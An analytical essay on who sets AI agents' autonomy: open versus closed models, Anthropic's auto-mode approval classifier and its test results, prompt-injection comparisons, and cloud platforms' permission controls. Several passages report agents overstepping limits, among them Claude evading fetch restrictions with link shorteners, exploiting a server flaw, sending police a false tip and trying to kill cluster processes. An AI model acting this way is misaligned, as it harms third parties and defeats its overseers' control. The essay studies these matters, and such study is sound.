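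Developers' control shifts to newer abilities rather than ending, though. They lose the ability to withhold seven-hour tasks at about the time they gain the ability to withhold 12-hour ones, so there are always some recent abilities that only they can supply. Premise 4 holds only for those abilities.

The edges of the band are imprecise. A horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and few owners would leave an agent alone with work it fails that often, so the tasks people hand over are shorter for both kinds of model. The horizons are also uncertain because METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

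*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for estimates of the window, because an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out in the ratio of a closed model's horizon to an open model's.

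### What could keep the window open longer

All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka and Epoch both note that developers may have had stronger models in private. Ergo's lag of 177 days runs from June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, two months earlier, and the lag from that announcement is about eight months. A developer can keep control for longer by holding a model back, but that also keeps the model from its own customers.

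Withholding a model also stops others from copying it. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them, which is much cheaper than discovering the same methods from scratch. Closed developers can forbid this in their terms, as Anthropic forbids customers to build competing products with Claude, and they can limit each account's requests. But a request to fix a bug looks the same whether a programmer or a rival laboratory sent it, and a rival can spread its requests over many accounts, though identity checks make that harder. Copying also can't reproduce everything. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may gain an advantage by training directly on their users' feedback, and open developers don't have those users.

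Most of the leading open models come from China, so their developers' access to chips matters as well. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

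If Moonshot were the only open developer, releasing a model every twelve months instead of every six would add three months to the average lag, even if each model arrived as close to the frontier as before. But American companies publish weights too. Without the Chinese models, Raschka's figure for 3 December would have been six months, for Ergo, instead of three, for Kimi. On those numbers, a completely effective chip rule would roughly double the window at first. After that, the window would depend on whether Amazon or another American company chose to publish something better.

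The price of using open-weight models is less of an obstacle than the difficulty of running them oneself. AISI estimated that, at model developers' advertised prices, a long attack run cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 on the closed Claude models. But in Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers complained most often about the cost of infrastructure (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%). Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough.

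### Models that are good enough

Frontier developers lost the ability to control many agents through API access some time ago, because builders can run those agents on open models. Axios quoted an AI investor who expects open models eventually to handle 95% of enterprise queries. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that a model good enough for routine tasks can cost up to 50 times less than a frontier model. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, measured by tokens, were open. If every frontier developer refused to serve an agent that reads complaints and pays refunds on broken kettles, the shop could run it on an open model the same week.

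Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, describes a market in which the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and open models later do those tasks at lower cost. A lead of a few months gives frontier developers a great deal of influence if most of the value and danger lie in the newest tasks, but very little if they lie in routine work repeated millions of times. The second possibility is more worrying for autonomy, because people are more likely to stop supervising an agent whose work has become routine.

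Some dangerous work can also be done without the best model. When the makers of Firefox fix a flaw, the repaired code becomes public before users receive the update, and it shows where the flaw was. In October, Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 study such fixes, and it produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 was several months behind the frontier, and because its weights are open, no developer could have refused the request.

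Open models may also be catching up. In Mozilla's fit, their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, though Dborin's forecast is a good reason not to count on that.

### Whether refusals drive agents out of sight

A common objection to strict developers is that the customers they turn away move to an open model, perhaps on their own machines, where no one monitors the agent or can warn them or cut them off. Some OpenClaw users considered doing this when Anthropic raised their costs. On this view, a lenient developer does more good because it can still monitor risky agents.

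Suppose a developer refuses to serve 100 unattended agents, each of which would have done one unit of harm. A share *m* of the owners move their agents to open models, and the rest add a human approver or give up. If each agent that moves does *r* times as much harm as it would have done on the closed model, and the others do none, total harm goes from 100 units to 100*mr*. The refusal increases total harm only if *mr* is greater than 1. If 40% of the owners move, *r* would have to be more than 2.5.

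Neither *r* nor *m* is well known. Missing filters and a weaker model's extra mistakes raise *r*, but a model that can't finish long attacks lowers it. The trouble of running open models keeps *m* below 1, though Mozilla found that half of developers already use both open and closed models, and they can switch easily. They will usually move to a hosting company, which can still see the requests, rather than to a machine at home.

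The strength of the objection also depends on how much the developer could see before the customer left. Over an API, an unattended refund agent looks the same as one that a clerk supervises, so the developer loses little information when that customer leaves. Requests for help with hacking reveal a lot, but hacking is also where serving a dangerous customer does the most damage. The objection is strongest for cases in between, such as small-scale fraud, which is visible in the requests but does limited harm before the developer can act.

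Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

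Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible harm. A wave of serious software flaws, nicknamed "Black October," followed. At the end of that month Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it," and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. Lambert points out that a working attack is only one step towards harm, and a hacker with Epoch's Firefox exploit would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website. However much harm there is, a few months' delay is worth more if defenders spend it repairing software.

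Governments have so far concentrated on the models that are easiest to control. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House scheme checks the hacking risks of some closed frontier models. It reportedly doesn't yet cover open models, the only ones whose developers can't correct a mistake after release.

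## Why frontier developers sell agent autonomy, and when they hold it back

For a few months after each new ability appears, frontier developers alone decide who gets it. Premise 5 is that they want to use that control to restrain autonomy. But since early 2025, the three largest suppliers have all started selling their own agents, and customers generally prefer an agent that interrupts them less.

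### From supplying models to selling agents

When AutoGPT came out, OpenAI sold access to the model it ran on. In January 2025 OpenAI released an agent of its own, Operator, which used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders. Operator handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and asked for confirmation before completing a purchase. Codex, a coding agent, followed in May. At first it worked in a sandbox without internet access, but within weeks OpenAI let users turn access on. In July, ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browsing with a research tool. AgentKit, released in October, gave other companies tools for building agents, including an approval step that they could add or leave out.

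Claude Code began as a tool for Anthropic's own staff and became public in February 2025. Anthropic extended the same approach to office work with Cowork in January 2026, and later began hosting customers' agents on its own servers. Google showed a browser agent, Mariner, in December 2024. It then opened its coding agent, Jules, to the public and added Antigravity, a programming environment where users hand whole tasks to agents.

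A business that once bought only a model can now get the model, the scaffold and the hosting from one company. Menlo estimates that frontier developers' own coding agents now account for most enterprise spending on AI coding. OpenAI has also hired OpenClaw's creator to work on personal agents.

### How Claude Code stopped asking

For its first year and a half, Claude Code by default asked the user before every command and file edit. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called these defaults "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged that they prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Users who wanted to do that could set up a sandbox or start the program with a flag that skipped every check.

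Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which another AI model approves actions in place of the user. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Before most other actions, such as running a command, a classifier looks at the user's messages and the action Claude proposes. It blocks actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed at systems outside the user's own, unless the user has clearly authorised them. The classifier doesn't see Claude's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

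| Date in 2026 | Default for individuals and small teams | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Before March | User approves each command and edit | Not yet released |
| March | Same | Preview on the Team plan |
| June | Same | Available to all users, including through cloud providers |
| 14 August | Auto mode, for new sessions | Still optional for Enterprise and API customers |
| Late October | Auto mode in most other Claude apps too | Enterprise administrators to get notice before their default changes |

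Anthropic justified the August change with an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

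The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by clicking "approve". A programmer looking at a command that would wipe the company's database would probably be more careful. Still, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests, which suggests that many don't read them closely.

By these figures, auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through and the testers let 86.4% through. Auto mode would therefore be safer than the testers unless the extra freedom led agents to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands. A careful reviewer who stopped 95% would do better than auto mode on the same work. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it called the mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action, and reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what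 the user wanted. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because auto mode was optional at the time, and those who chose it may have worked differently.

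The change made Claude Code more autonomous, but it also gave Anthropic more say over what the agent does. Anthropic wrote more than twenty default rules on what to block. Users can edit the rules, but the classifier never approves sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To do that, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Why fewer interruptions pay

A long-running agent uses far more computing than a chatbot, partly because the scaffold resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. If a run starts with *s* tokens and each turn adds *a* more, the scaffold sends *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens over *n* turns.

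A developer that charges by the token has a reason to want agent runs that last longer than a person would sit and approve, because each turn resends the conversation so far. A five-message chat that starts with 1,000 tokens and adds 500 with each message sends 10,000 tokens in all. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 in each of 50 turns sends 2.95 million, or 295 times as many. At the full price of Claude Opus 5.5, the chat costs 4 cents and the agent $11.80. Prompt caching reduces those costs to about 2 cents and $1.11. Doubling the agent's run to 100 turns multiplies its input by 3.7.

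Selling more tokens can't be the whole explanation for auto mode. Anthropic first made it the default on flat-fee plans, where extra use costs the company money until the customer reaches a limit. It left the mode optional for API customers, who pay for every token. It also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's computing. Winning subscribers and moving them to more expensive plans seems a likelier motive than selling tokens directly. Anthropic advertises that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though the teams that adopted it early may have been the keenest to begin with.

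Competition among agent products has the same effect. OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling agents that work without asking, and Anthropic was competing on how safely its own did so. It paid a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude's auto mode with Auto-review, the automatic approval system in OpenAI's Codex. The testers tried 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while about 42 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review, and about 137 did with Codex's checks switched off. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

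This is roughly what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices attract recruits and customers and rivals copy them. He presents it as a counterweight to a commercial race to the bottom, which he accepts is real. For approvals, the race to the top has improved the automatic checks but gives neither company a reason to bring back human approval.

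Developers also want autonomous agents for their own research. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Quartz (2026) reported that in a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. The figure is based on self-assessment, and it is hard for people to judge their own output accurately.

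Supervision limits how much faster such research can go. If people must still do work that takes up a share *h* of a project's original time, the project can go at most 1/*h* times as fast, however quick the agents are. The limit is ten times as fast at 10% and twenty times at 5%, so a developer that halves the time its staff spend checking agents doubles its maximum speed. A developer competing for a lead over rivals has a reason to reduce supervision even if no customer has asked for it.

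Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the time the company published its account of using AI to speed up its research.

### What Anthropic's delay restricts

There is good evidence that developers sometimes give up time and money for safety. In late summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training after their agents took real-world actions against instructions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

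Unlike those pauses, the one Amodei announced on 30 November did not follow an incident. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff moved to work such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

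None of this changed what customers' agents are allowed to do. Rojas noted that Anthropic's current models remain available, so someone running Claude Code in auto mode on 29 November could still run it with the same settings on 1 December.

| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on the autonomy of customers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay of at least six weeks | Capability of the next model | None now; agents that can handle longer tasks may arrive later |
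| Pause on general release | Access to new models, because of misuse | None on current models |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic's own use of new models in capabilities research | None |

The six-week delay might limit autonomy indirectly, since a stronger model makes it worth leaving an agent alone for longer. But the effect is probably small. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figures differ because, although Anthropic may lose six weeks of its lead on one training run, its researchers keep working during the delay and can use what they learn when the run starts.

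Lifland, whose group forecasts AI progress, was more impressed by the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept the wait in place as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

The wait is also the measure closest to a limit on autonomy. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks this would be dangerous for any company to do, and proposes a law that would at first require a wait of 60 to 90 days. But a waiting period only determines when a developer may start using a model for this research. Anthropic's experiment does not specify how closely people must supervise the model after the fifteenth day.

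Some critics doubt the motives behind such announcements. In June, Anthropic had backed a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries also stopped and could verify one another's compliance, because "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that this call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. Earlier, Anthropic had removed an explicit commitment to pause from its safety policy, according to PC Gamer. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead the field encourages others to race too, and that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't.

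The November delay is nevertheless better evidence of restraint than the June statement. Anthropic acted without waiting for anyone else, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when bad news for investors would have been particularly unwelcome. It held back the improvement of AI models, which Amodei had said in September he wanted to slow. His plan never covered how much freedom customers give their agents. In the last week of October, between his two essays on slowing down, Anthropic was due to make automatic approval the default in most of its apps.

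### When the developer runs the agent itself

Developers also set agents' autonomy when testing models and using them at work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real systems. It exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that required payment or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

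The best-documented case began with a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything and sending anything destructive, but left the model free to submit forms. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved killing and sent the police a tip, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

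The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation that most of the reported cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

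In this deployment, Anthropic trained the model, wrote the instructions, chose the tools, ran the agent and set its task, so it faced none of the difficulties that make API customers' agents hard to observe. It could have blocked form submissions in the browser tool, but instead it gave the model live internet access and an incomplete list of prohibitions. It took nearly three months to report what had happened.

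A complete record of an agent's actions helps only if a person or program is checking it for the right thing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic added to its tests in August, which blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and alerts a person. The classifier probably would not have stopped the police tip even if it had been running in July, because the model was allowed to use the internet. After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

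That was a real restriction on agents, and quick to apply once Anthropic had decided on it. It limits the agents' reach more than their autonomy, since they can still run unsupervised inside closed test environments. It inconvenienced only Anthropic, whereas cutting off the web for customers' agents would have made its products much less useful.

Anthropic's ordinary use of Claude carries larger risks than a false tip. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and to delete others, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode, which is also the default for Anthropic's own staff, blocked the commands. In earlier incidents, Claude tried to alter a live database and copied an engineer's access token to another internal system. Anthropic's usage policy applies to its customers, so limits on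 its own use of Claude depend on the company's own rules. It has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees', and Amodei wants a law to require this of every frontier company.

### Owning both the model and the agent

Vertical integration, in which one company makes both the model and the agent product, gives developers a much better view of how agents behave. Anthropic learned from Claude Code's approval requests that users approve nearly everything, which it could not have learned from API traffic. It could then design a replacement for the requests, test it, pay for the extra computing and, a week after announcing the change, make it the default for new sessions on several plans. A hobbyist who writes a scaffold can't easily do any of this.

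The company that profits when its agent asks for approval less often also chooses the evidence that this is safe. Anthropic ran the study of 1,053 testers and paid for the comparison with Codex. It did publish unfavourable figures, including the 17% of real cases that its classifier missed. But a company with poorer results, or less interest in publishing them, could have made the same change to its defaults.

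Outside scaffold builders also want agents that interrupt people less, so separating model developers from agent builders wouldn't remove the incentive. But selling agents gives the same incentive to the model developer, the one company that might otherwise have restrained everybody's scaffolds. A developer that only sold models could require every agent to get a person's approval before spending money, though it would lose some API sales. A developer that also sells agents would have to accept the same interruptions in its own product or explain why its customers needed stricter rules than it did.

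So far, developers have held back autonomy when they feared catastrophic misuse, when their own agents had caused an embarrassing incident, or, in Anthropic's case, when a customer wanted weapons that choose their own targets. They have also given large customers' administrators extra time before making automatic approval the default. For routine work, developers have mostly been removing approval requirements, and premise 5 doesn't hold.

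They may still be willing to require automatic checks. Anthropic would find it awkward to insist that a shop clerk approve every $40 refund when its own coding agent no longer asks programmers about most commands. It could more easily require the shop's agent to run behind a classifier like its own, or build one into the service that hosts the agent.

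## Cloud platforms, employers and users who set an agent's autonomy

The shop with the refund agent may never deal with Anthropic directly. It can build on an agent platform, such as Microsoft's or Amazon's, which offers models from several developers and supplies the permission settings itself. On both, the provider fixes a few limits, sets defaults for others and leaves the rest to the customer, whose administrators decide how much control to give individual workers.

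### Building an agent in Microsoft Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio lets employees who aren't programmers build agents. Suppose a supervisor at the shop builds one to answer complaints and adds a tool that pays refunds. Under the defaults listed in Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, the agent may use the tool whenever it judges from the conversation that it should, and the option "Ask the end user before running" is set to No. Microsoft recommends turning the option on for sensitive or regulated work and for changes made on a user's behalf, but the supervisor can ignore the advice.

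Turning on confirmation might not help the shop much. If the agent chats with customers on the shop's website, the end user is the customer, who will readily confirm their own refund. The question might catch a refund for the wrong order, but no member of staff has to approve the refund. In Creatio, another business-software platform, whoever writes an approval rule also chooses who receives the request, and can choose the person chatting with the agent, according to Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation*.

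Microsoft has since announced a firmer control that doesn't depend on the agent's instructions. Its roadmap entry *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (1 September 2026) describes a switch for each tool that pauses the agent until a person approves the action, approves it for the rest of the session or denies it. Microsoft planned to release the switch that month.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a feature called "human supervision", which emails a reviewer when the agent needs confirmation. The model's own behaviour triggers the email, so Microsoft warns customers not to rely on the feature as a fail-safe. Its preview guide lists only two current models that support it, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. If nobody answers the email, the agent waits until the request times out and then stops. The builder can turn the feature off by removing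 every reviewer. With this feature, the shop hears about a doubtful refund only if training has made the model inclined to ask, whereas a switch on the refund tool leaves the decision to the supervisor.

The supervisor can also add an event trigger, so that an incoming email starts the agent with nobody present. Microsoft requires these triggers to run on the builder's own sign-in. An agent built by somebody with access to payroll records might therefore show those records to colleagues without that access, and Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes a warning about this that appears before the builder publishes the agent.

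An administrator can overrule the supervisor here. Microsoft's *Data policy example* explains how an administrator can block event triggers in any part of the company. A builder who tries to add one there gets an error message and advice to contact the administrator. This one setting can prevent new agents there from starting work in response to outside events.

By contrast, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant Microsoft sells with its office software, asks the user by default before it sends data to an outside service through a plugin. For requests that only read data, the user can usually choose "always allow" to stop being asked. Microsoft normally doesn't offer that option for requests that create, change or delete something.

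### Rules between the agent and its tools at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, aims its AgentCore service at programmers, who write the agent and run it on AWS machines. AgentCore's main permission control sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor, because hidden instructions in a message can change what it does. It also warns that relying mainly on human approval reduces the agent's autonomy and tires the people giving approval.

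AWS gives the example of an online retailer's refund agent. Once the retailer attaches a set of rules to the gateway, the gateway blocks every tool request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. The retailer could permit refunds under $500 and forbid refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The gateway would then block a $40 refund on a four-month-old order, whatever the model wrote. It can also hide from the model any tools that the rules would always block.

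These rules have gaps that the customer has to close. They cover only requests that pass through the gateway, so they don't stop an agent that can reach the payment system another way. The customer must also choose whether to enforce the rules or only log what they would have blocked. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes the logging option as a way to test rules before enforcing them. The gateway can check the size of a refund but not whether the kettle was really broken.

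A limit on the size of each refund also doesn't limit the number of refunds. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes further rules that depend on what has already happened in a session. They can require an approval before a transfer, stop an action after a set number of repeats, or keep a running total under a budget. But if every complaint starts a new session, the counts and totals reset each time, so two hundred complaints a day, each within a $50 session budget, could still cost the shop $10,000 a day.

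People can also loosen a rule by accident. In one AWS example, a rule gives bulk discounts on everything except limited editions. An editor adds a condition so that the exception covers only orders of more than 200 limited-edition items. The new rule looks stricter because it's longer, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the old rule denied. AWS supplies software that compares the two versions and labels the new one "more permissive".

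AgentCore limits running time too. By default a machine closes after 15 idle minutes and in any case after eight hours, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*. The customer can shorten these periods or, within a ceiling, lengthen them. Until August 2026 the ceiling was eight hours. Then AWS introduced a second type of machine on which sessions can last 14 days, according to Tarre (2026), *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*. This required no change to any model. AWS presents the limit as a way to save resources, and it was never much of a check on autonomy, because a session can resume on a new machine without anyone reviewing what the agent did on the old one.

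| Who sets it | Copilot Studio | AgentCore |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, permanently | Event triggers use the builder's sign-in | A machine runs for at most 8 hours or 14 days, depending on its type |
| Provider, by default | Agent uses its tools without asking | A machine closes after 15 idle minutes or 8 hours; no tool rules until the customer attaches some |
| Administrator | Can block event triggers and whole agents | Can enforce tool rules, change time limits and say who may stop a session |
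| Builder | Adds tools, triggers and approval steps | Writes the agent and connects its tools to the gateway |
| Worker | Approves or declines, if the builder has included a request | Has whatever controls the customer's own software offers |

The smaller platform Dust divides the choice between administrator and worker more clearly. In Dust's *Customizable tool approval settings for MCP tools* (2025), the administrator marks each tool as high stake, low stake or "never ask". The agent always asks before using a high-stake tool, but a worker can tell it to stop asking about a low-stake one. A shop could mark refunds as high stake and order look-ups as low stake, so that clerks could turn off approval requests for look-ups but not for refunds.

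Model developers don't set anything in the table. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, and a customer can switch between them and keep the same triggers and approval steps. Microsoft can also change the model an existing agent uses. In October 2025 it began retiring GPT-4o for most Copilot Studio agents and made GPT-4.1 the default.

### Who can switch an agent off

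On Microsoft's platform, an administrator can block an agent for the whole organisation or write rules that block risky agents automatically. Microsoft says only staff in two administrator roles can approve a new agent or assign an owner to one that has none. But a block doesn't always stop the agent. If the agent was built with SharePoint or Foundry, two other Microsoft products, blocking it in the main administration page removes it only from Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft. To be surer, an administrator can disable the agent's identity, which Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* says prevents it from signing in.

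On AWS, any person or program with a particular permission can end a running agent session immediately. AWS's *Stop a running session* also requires the caller to know the session's identifier. The customer decides who has the permission, so a clerk who notices a string of bad refunds may have to find a colleague who can stop the agent.

Employers also have some control over agents they never bought. Microsoft shows administrators which of their company's devices are running OpenClaw and lets them apply policies to them. Anthropic could make OpenClaw more expensive by changing its billing, but it couldn't keep the program off an office laptop.

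### What people do with the settings

A study that Anthropic published in February 2026 shows how people used such controls. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests to use a tool) that thousands of customers' agents made through its API. Claude read each call with its context and estimated how risky the action was, how independently the agent was acting and whether a person was involved. Anthropic could also follow whole sessions in Claude Code, though nearly all of them involved programming.

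Claude Code users relied less on manual approval as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

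That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. The approval data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so users who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted less supervision from the beginning. Interruptions aren't always supervision either. In a sample of 500,000, 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

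The study also shows how long a default can last, since even heavy users kept some form of approval in most sessions when Claude Code still asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, so new users now start from a much looser setting.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell slightly, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users brought smaller tasks.

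In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws.

The 73% is an upper bound on human involvement. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a customer's message for human involvement when the agent was only sorting messages. At least 27% of the sampled calls, or about 270,000, therefore had no visible human involvement. But the bound applies only to what appears in the request, and a person may have checked some of those calls afterwards.

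Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of jobs with an irreversible step could be much higher, because an agent may make many harmless calls before it does one thing it can't undo. If the average job took 20 calls and none had more than one irreversible step, 16% of jobs would have included one.

Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test the output and usually undo a mistake. No other field had more than a few per cent. Some of the calls from other fields were riskier. Agents that moved containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory scored 4.8 out of 10 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

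### Whether models could handle more autonomy than they get

Anthropic infers from these data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its three pieces of evidence differ in strength.

The weakest is a comparison with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. But METR measures how long the task takes a person, while Anthropic measures how long Claude runs, and Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes.

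Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. More autonomy clearly didn't ruin the results. But Anthropic released new models in those months, so staff may have trusted Claude more because it had improved, even if they had always let it do as much as it could.

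There is probably an overhang between the autonomy Claude can handle and the autonomy users give it, although nobody knows how large. The strongest evidence is that Claude's longest turns grew smoothly. If capability alone determined how long Claude worked, those turns should have jumped in length with each new model. Users don't all change models on the same day, which could blur a jump, but Anthropic's explanation that people were gradually learning to trust the product fits the rest of its data.

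Even a modest overhang weakens the case for restraining agents by controlling new models, because customers can keep giving more freedom to the models they already have while a developer delays the next one. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining until January does not reduce the overhang.

### The model, the user and the product

Anthropic also concludes that an agent's autonomy is "co-constructed" by the model, its user and the surrounding product. The model limits its own autonomy when it stops to ask the user something. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. When Claude stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asking for approval before acting only 11% of the time. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but acknowledges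 that it may ask at the wrong moments and that features of Claude Code, such as one that makes it plan first, may affect how often it asks.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), shows the user's part more clearly. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. One instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, and one from an expert led to about twelve.

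Experts also choose different work, which explains part of that gap. After adjusting for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up a five-level scale of expertise came with about 9% more actions, or about 41% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. So even with similar models and similar work, users who understand the job better get noticeably more independent action from the model. The follow-up leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use, so it misses the most autonomous agents.

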